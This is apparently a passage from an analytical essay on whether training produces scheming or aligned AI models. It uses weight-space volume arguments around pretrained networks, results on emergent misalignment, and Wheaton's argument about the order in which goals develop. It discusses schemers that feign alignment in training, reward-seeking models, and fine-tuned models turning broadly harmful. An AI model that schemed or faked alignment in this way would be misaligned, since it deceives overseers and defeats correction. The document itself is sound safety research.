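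The odds of a schemer against an aligned model are only part of the calculation. If training rewards flattery or cheating on tests, an aligned model would lose reward and might not be among the solutions. The main alternatives to schemers would then be fitness-seekers and kludges. A fitness-seeker needs a specific goal, but it may need a shorter chain of reasoning than a schemer to reach the same behaviour. A kludge's goals have to match the training tasks closely, which should take many bits to specify, but a huge number of kludges may match equally well. A schemer with 256 times the volume of an aligned model would still be unlikely if kludges had a million times the aligned model's volume.

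The follow-up also warns that behavioural selection leaves out how a system's motivations change when it reflects on them, which might be the main influence. It says motivations will probably keep changing in deployment, especially as systems get better at remembering, communicating with one another and controlling their own learning. A volume calculation based on the training data has the same limitation, since it covers only the goals a model has when training ends.

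## Volume around a pretrained network and the goals formed in later training

The volume calculations so far start from random parameters. Developers of modern language models pretrain a randomly initialized network to predict the next token in a large amount of text, then fine-tune it on example answers and apply reinforcement learning. If a model acquires its goals in these later stages, SGD starts from the pretrained weights, θ<sub>0</sub>, when those goals form, and the volume near those weights may matter far more than the total volume.

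Each stage of real training starts at one point in parameter space and covers a limited distance. A solution could occupy a huge share of the space and still be out of reach, because nearly all of that share lies beyond that distance. The initialization distribution could still give the right answer for a learner that sampled from the posterior. Such a learner would treat the pretraining text and all later data as one training set, so the order of the data would make no difference.

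### A measure centred on the pretrained weights

A simple alternative gives each parameter setting a weight proportional to

exp(−|θ − θ<sub>0</sub>|² / 2σ²)

Here |θ − θ<sub>0</sub>| is the distance from the pretrained parameters, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Drawing from this distribution means adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pretrained parameter. One then keeps the parameter settings that do well in later training and compares the total weight of the schemers with that of the aligned models.

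Suppose an aligned solution and a schemer solution are equally wide and fit the later training data equally well, but the aligned one lies at a squared distance of 20σ² from θ<sub>0</sub> and the schemer at 40σ². The exponential is e<sup>−10</sup> for the aligned solution and e<sup>−20</sup> for the schemer, so the odds are e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000 to one, in favour of the aligned model. If the distances were swapped, the same odds would favour the schemer.

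These distances are from θ<sub>0</sub> to the nearest point of each solution. A random draw is usually much farther from θ<sub>0</sub>, at a squared distance of about 7 billion σ² in a model with 7 billion parameters, because every parameter contributes a little. Most of that movement is in directions that the solution does not constrain.

Width also matters. If both solutions constrain ten directions and the scheming one is three times as wide in each, its volume is larger by a factor of 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000, which slightly more than offsets the extra distance.

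The local measure weakens the argument that schemers are free to have many different goals, such as paperclips, staples or hydrogen, and that each goal adds to their volume. Around θ<sub>0</sub>, a goal adds much volume only if a small change to the pretrained network would produce it. It would take about 22,000 separate schemer solutions at a squared distance of 40σ² from θ<sub>0</sub> to match the volume of one aligned solution at 20σ², and goals farther away would add very little.

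The right value of σ presumably depends on how far later training moves the weights. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured this distance in several openly released models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Shiromani also compared each update's effect on the model's outputs with the effect of a random weight change of the same size.

| Training stage | Size of the change, relative to the weights | Effect on outputs, relative to a random change |
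|---|---|---|
| A long stretch of pretraining | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 times |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 times |
| Reinforcement learning straight after pretraining | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 times |
| Training on preferences between pairs of answers | 0.01–0.1% | 378–22,570 times |

Reinforcement learning kept the weights very close to their starting point, but fine-tuning on example answers moved them more than a hundred times as far, so no single σ suits every stage.

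A bigger problem, shown in the last column, is that a random change affects the outputs much less than a typical reinforcement learning update of the same length. Because the effect grows with the square of the distance, the random change would have to be about 27 times as long to match the update's effect. With σ set to match the update's length, nearly all the draws behave like the original model. A larger σ includes bigger changes in behaviour, but mostly not the ones that training would make, because the Gaussian weights every direction equally while reinforcement learning strongly favours a few. So even around θ<sub>0</sub>, SGD's chance of reaching a class of models could differ greatly from that class's share of the volume.

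### How many directions later training has to change

Earlier research had already suggested that fine-tuning needs surprisingly little room. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta showed in 2020 that it often succeeds within a small random subspace of the parameters, as Gan and Isola (2026) recount in *Neural Thickets*. In experiments of this kind, the researcher freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a short list of numbers, *z*:

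θ = θ<sub>0</sub> + **R***z*

**R** is a fixed random matrix that spreads the *d* numbers in *z* over all the parameters. The smallest *d* that gives good performance is the task's intrinsic dimension.

This number is evidence about volume because of how subspaces intersect. In three-dimensional space, a random line through a point will almost always meet a given plane, which constrains one direction, but almost always miss a given line, which constrains two. In general, a random *d*-dimensional subspace can be expected to meet a flat set of solutions only if that set constrains at most *d* directions. So if fine-tuning works with a small *d*, the solutions near θ<sub>0</sub> probably leave almost every direction free. Gan and Isola also mention a 2026 result by Morris and colleagues, in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters.

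Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, tried an even simpler change. They added one learned vector to the internal signals at each layer, the same for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 language models, average accuracy rose from 62.0% before training to 74.6% with these vectors. It rose to 74.5% with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to each weight matrix. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the vectors contained about 40,000 numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

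A constant push is the same for every input, so the ability to treat inputs differently must come from the pretrained weights. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already has most of the skill and later training mainly switches it on. Their tests with arbitrary rules partly support this. When they reduced a trained LoRA to the part that was the same for all inputs, it kept 92% of its benefit on simple operations such as copying the input, but only 74% on a made-up letter cipher or lookup table.

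In the volume argument, *a* (the bits that specify an aligned model's goal) and *k* (the bits that specify a schemer's extra requirements) therefore now include only the bits that pretraining has not supplied.

### How densely task solutions surround pretrained weights

Guess and Check is hopeless for a large model that starts from random parameters, but Gan and Isola found that it works around pretrained ones. They define the density of solutions as

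δ(*m*) = *P*[*s*(θ<sub>0</sub> + ε) ≥ *s*(θ<sub>0</sub>) + *m*]

where *s* is the score on a task, *m* is the required improvement and ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 for each parameter. This is a volume under the measure centred on θ<sub>0</sub>.

They made 500 copies of each of several Qwen2.5 language models, adding random noise to each copy. As model size increased from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of noisy copies that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% to 64% on school mathematics problems and from 8% to 60% on a number puzzle called Countdown.

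If noise only shuffled the scores a little, about half the copies would match or beat the original by chance, so the figures for the largest model are less impressive than they sound. But the share of copies that improved by larger margins, such as 5%, also rose with model size. Gan and Isola then drew 5,000 perturbations, kept the 50 that did best on 200 training problems and combined the resulting models' answers by vote. With the same amount of training computation, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning, although it required running 50 models on each question.

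Part of the improvement was superficial. On the school problems, a model with 3 billion parameters gained 19.0 percentage points from putting correct answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems the original model had got wrong. Adding noise to untrained networks produced almost no improvement, and the method also failed with GPT-2.

The perturbed copies that gained most on one task tended to get worse on others, and this pattern was stronger in larger models. To find out why the copies varied, Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue simple curves. After pretraining on many types of curve, adding random noise to the weights produced continuations that resembled the various types. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the noise produced very little variety, and without pretraining it barely changed the continuations.

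If goals work the same way, the ones near θ<sub>0</sub> should resemble those of the people and characters in the pretraining text. Gan and Isola suggest there might be dense regions of "personalities" as well as skills, but they measured only task scores, on which a schemer and an aligned model would both do well. Sampling 5,000 copies would also usually miss a class of models that fills less than one part in 5,000 of the neighbourhood.

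### Narrow and general misalignment

Emergent misalignment shows more directly how later training changes a model's character. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned aligned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers, such as praising dictators, to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the models' answers were harmful 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48.

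The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that training on secure code did not cause the effect, and that it was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model.

At least two kinds of solution would fit the insecure code. With a narrow solution, the model writes flawed code but otherwise behaves as before, while with a general one it behaves badly everywhere. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues compared the two by measures of efficiency and stability and found the general solution much easier to reach. The measure centred on θ<sub>0</sub> gives more weight to solutions that require a smaller change or tolerate larger disturbances, so the result suggests that the general solution has more local volume. It does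 not measure the total volume of either kind.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training would lead a model to a narrow solution instead of the general one. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using different schedules. None produced a model that was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower training loss, and the apparent differences shrank as the researchers collected more answers. They say the runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima with the same problem.

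The general solution may be close because the network already represents badly behaved characters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies an internal feature that pushes a model towards misalignment when researchers activate it artificially. The pretraining documents that activate it most strongly quote morally questionable characters. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar overlap in the weights. When researchers removed weights linked to harmful answers in one subject, later fine-tuning on another subject often caused less misalignment.

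Nadaf tested the idea in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model read identical answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after that of a careful one. The differences in its activations were similar across four unrelated topics, which gave a small set of shared directions.

Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model's signals produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it did not isolate a narrow solution. The model had also already gone through instruction training, so the directions may not have come from pretraining.

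In the part of weight space corresponding to these directions, the loss curved about seven times as much as in a random set of directions of the same size. High curvature meant less volume in the earlier sections, but around a pretrained network it can also mean that a different behaviour is closer.

Suppose a behaviour appears once the network's outputs have changed by a certain amount along one direction. With seven times the curvature, the network has to move only 1/√7, or 38%, as far. A squared distance of 20σ² then becomes about 2.9σ², which raises the density by a factor of about 5,300. The region is also only 38% as wide, so the net gain is a factor of about 2,000.

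These models misbehave openly and have no plan to wait for a better opportunity, so none of them is a schemer. But the experiments show that a small amount of later training can change a model's character far beyond the subject of the training data, and that the result seems to depend on what the model could already represent.

### Whether pretraining brings aligned models or schemers closer

On an optimistic view, pretraining makes human-like goals easy to learn, because later training only has to make the model act on concepts it already has, such as honesty. Arbitrary long-term goals don't have this advantage. If the solutions closest to the pretrained network imitate ordinary human characters, most of the schemers that dominate a count of possible goals would be too far away to matter.

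On a more worrying reading of the same evidence, pretraining could reduce *k* at least as much as it reduces *a*, because a pretrained model may already have most of what a schemer needs beyond its goal. It may be able to plan, predict what people want to hear and recognize that a developer is training it. Pretraining text also describes many people who hide their intentions to gain power, so a schemer near θ<sub>0</sub> might have a familiar goal, such as influence or survival, instead of a random one.

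In the two-solution example, the dispute is about which solution lies at 20σ² and which at 40σ². Emergent misalignment shows that some bad characters are close to the pretrained network, but it requires training data that reward bad behaviour. Ordinary training rewards good behaviour, which both a schemer and an aligned model provide.

Hubinger's position partly fits each reading. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's post, he said he was most worried about deceptive alignment, his term for scheming, "coming after pre-training". He thought it was unlikely, though not impossible, in a model that has only learned to predict text.

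### Wheaton's argument from the order of development

David Wheaton agrees that pretraining is unlikely to produce a schemer, but he thinks later training is unlikely to produce one either. He puts the probability that scheming emerges by default in a transformative AI system below 1%. His argument is about the order in which a model acquires four properties:

- It pursues goals at all.
- Its goals extend beyond the current training episode.
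- It understands the goal its developers intend.
- It understands that it is in training and that its actions affect how training changes it.

By the time fine-tuning begins, a model should already understand roughly what its developers want, because the text it was pretrained on is full of instructions, requests and moral judgements. It is unlikely to have a long-term goal that would give it a reason to scheme, because the pretraining loss scores each token separately and the model gains nothing by predicting one token badly to make later ones easier to predict.

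Fine-tuning may then give the model a slightly wrong goal. Wheaton assumes that some training examples will reward the intended behaviour over the behaviour this goal would lead to, like the CoinRun levels with the coin in an unusual place. A model without long-term goals has no reason to hide the difference, so it makes a mistake and loses reward. SGD can then correct the model by redirecting its goal to a concept the model already has. The model would become a schemer only if it acquired a separate long-term goal before SGD made this correction.

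Wheaton also considers a model whose understanding of the intended goal is flawed. If the model's own goal is this flawed version, it can't pretend to be aligned, because its understanding doesn't distinguish its own goal from the intended one. When the flaw lowers its reward, SGD should improve its understanding and its goal together.

He gives another reason why SGD would not build a schemer piece by piece. Let *x* be how far into the future a model's goals extend and *y* how well it understands that it is in training. If scheming adds reward in proportion to *xy*, the slope of that reward with respect to *x* is proportional to *y*, and the slope with respect to *y* is proportional to *x*. Both slopes are zero when *x* and *y* are zero, so the reward from scheming does not push SGD to increase either one.

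This works only as long as nothing else increases *x* or *y*. Wheaton thought that a model would learn nothing about its own situation from most web text, but text about language models and their training is now common, and developers often tell a model that it is an AI system. That makes *y* positive early on. Training on long projects could then give the model longer-term goals because they are useful for those projects. Wheaton expects developers to begin with shorter tasks, which would give them time to correct the model's goal, but he has no measurement of how long that takes.

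His argument also requires the reward to match the intended goal. Otherwise, the corrections will move the model's goal towards whatever earns the reward. Wheaton treats models that pursue reward directly as a separate danger, so his figure of less than 1% doesn't cover them.

The argument is about path dependence as much as volume. Even if schemers occupied most of the volume around θ<sub>0</sub>, SGD could reach an aligned model first and stay there. Wheaton makes a reasonable case that the usual order of training favours this outcome, but putting the probability of scheming below 1% would require much more confidence in that order than the evidence so far supports.

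### How long reinforcement learning could weaken the local picture

Several results suggest that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to where it started. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find those whose outputs differ least from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. Fine-tuning on example answers can change the outputs much more. *PRISM* (2026) examined two model families over 960 steps of reinforcement learning and found that most of the change in the weights occurred within the first 200 to 400 steps.

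*The Path Not Taken* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning remains anchored to the original model and moves the weights in directions of low curvature. This could be true together with Shiromani's finding that reinforcement learning updates change the outputs hundreds of times more than random updates do, although the two seem to conflict. A direction can be flatter than the few steepest ones and still be much steeper than a random direction.

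Many methods also keep the model close on purpose by penalizing KL divergence from the original. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability

π(*y*|*x*) ∝ π<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*) e<sup>*r*(*x*,*y*)/β</sup>

where π<sub>0</sub> is the original model's probability and *r* is the reward. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep the odds they had before. But the penalty applies only to outputs on the training prompts, where a schemer and an aligned model can give the same answers, so it doesn't hold back one more than the other.

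A model can also change internally even if its weights or outputs stay close to the original model's. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks which internal features are active during training. The overlap with the original model's active features fell steadily from 100% to about 72%, with the largest changes in the last layers.

Reinforcement learning also does more than bring out what the original model did readily. On long interactive tasks, a model in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) scored 86.9 in a single attempt after training, while the original scored 58.9 with the best of four attempts counted. Four attempts are too few to rule out that the original could sometimes do what the trained model does, since a behaviour it produced 1% of the time would appear in only about 4% of sets of four. In the same experiments, a run without a KL penalty began to lose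 variety in its behaviour after about 70 steps and stopped improving.

Later training may change a pretrained network most when it involves new kinds of task. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) gives a proof that, in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, a model's language can drift arbitrarily far while the model still earns the maximum expected reward. The paper hypothesizes that practical training causes this drift when a task requires behaviour the original model lacks. On familiar tasks, training can draw on existing behaviour, so little drift should occur.

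Longer training on unfamiliar tasks would call for a larger σ. If σ² grows tenfold, the solutions that were at squared distances of 20σ² and 40σ² are now at 2 and 4 times the new σ², and the odds between them fall from about 22,000:1 to about 2.7:1 (e<sup>1</sup>). A schemer's greater distance from the pretrained weights would then offer little protection, and the number and width of the solutions of each kind would matter more.

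Centring the measure on a later checkpoint might not resolve this problem. After long training on projects that take days or weeks, that checkpoint might already have long-term goals, and the models around it could be very different from those around θ<sub>0</sub>. None of these studies measured how the local volumes of schemers and aligned models change over such training.
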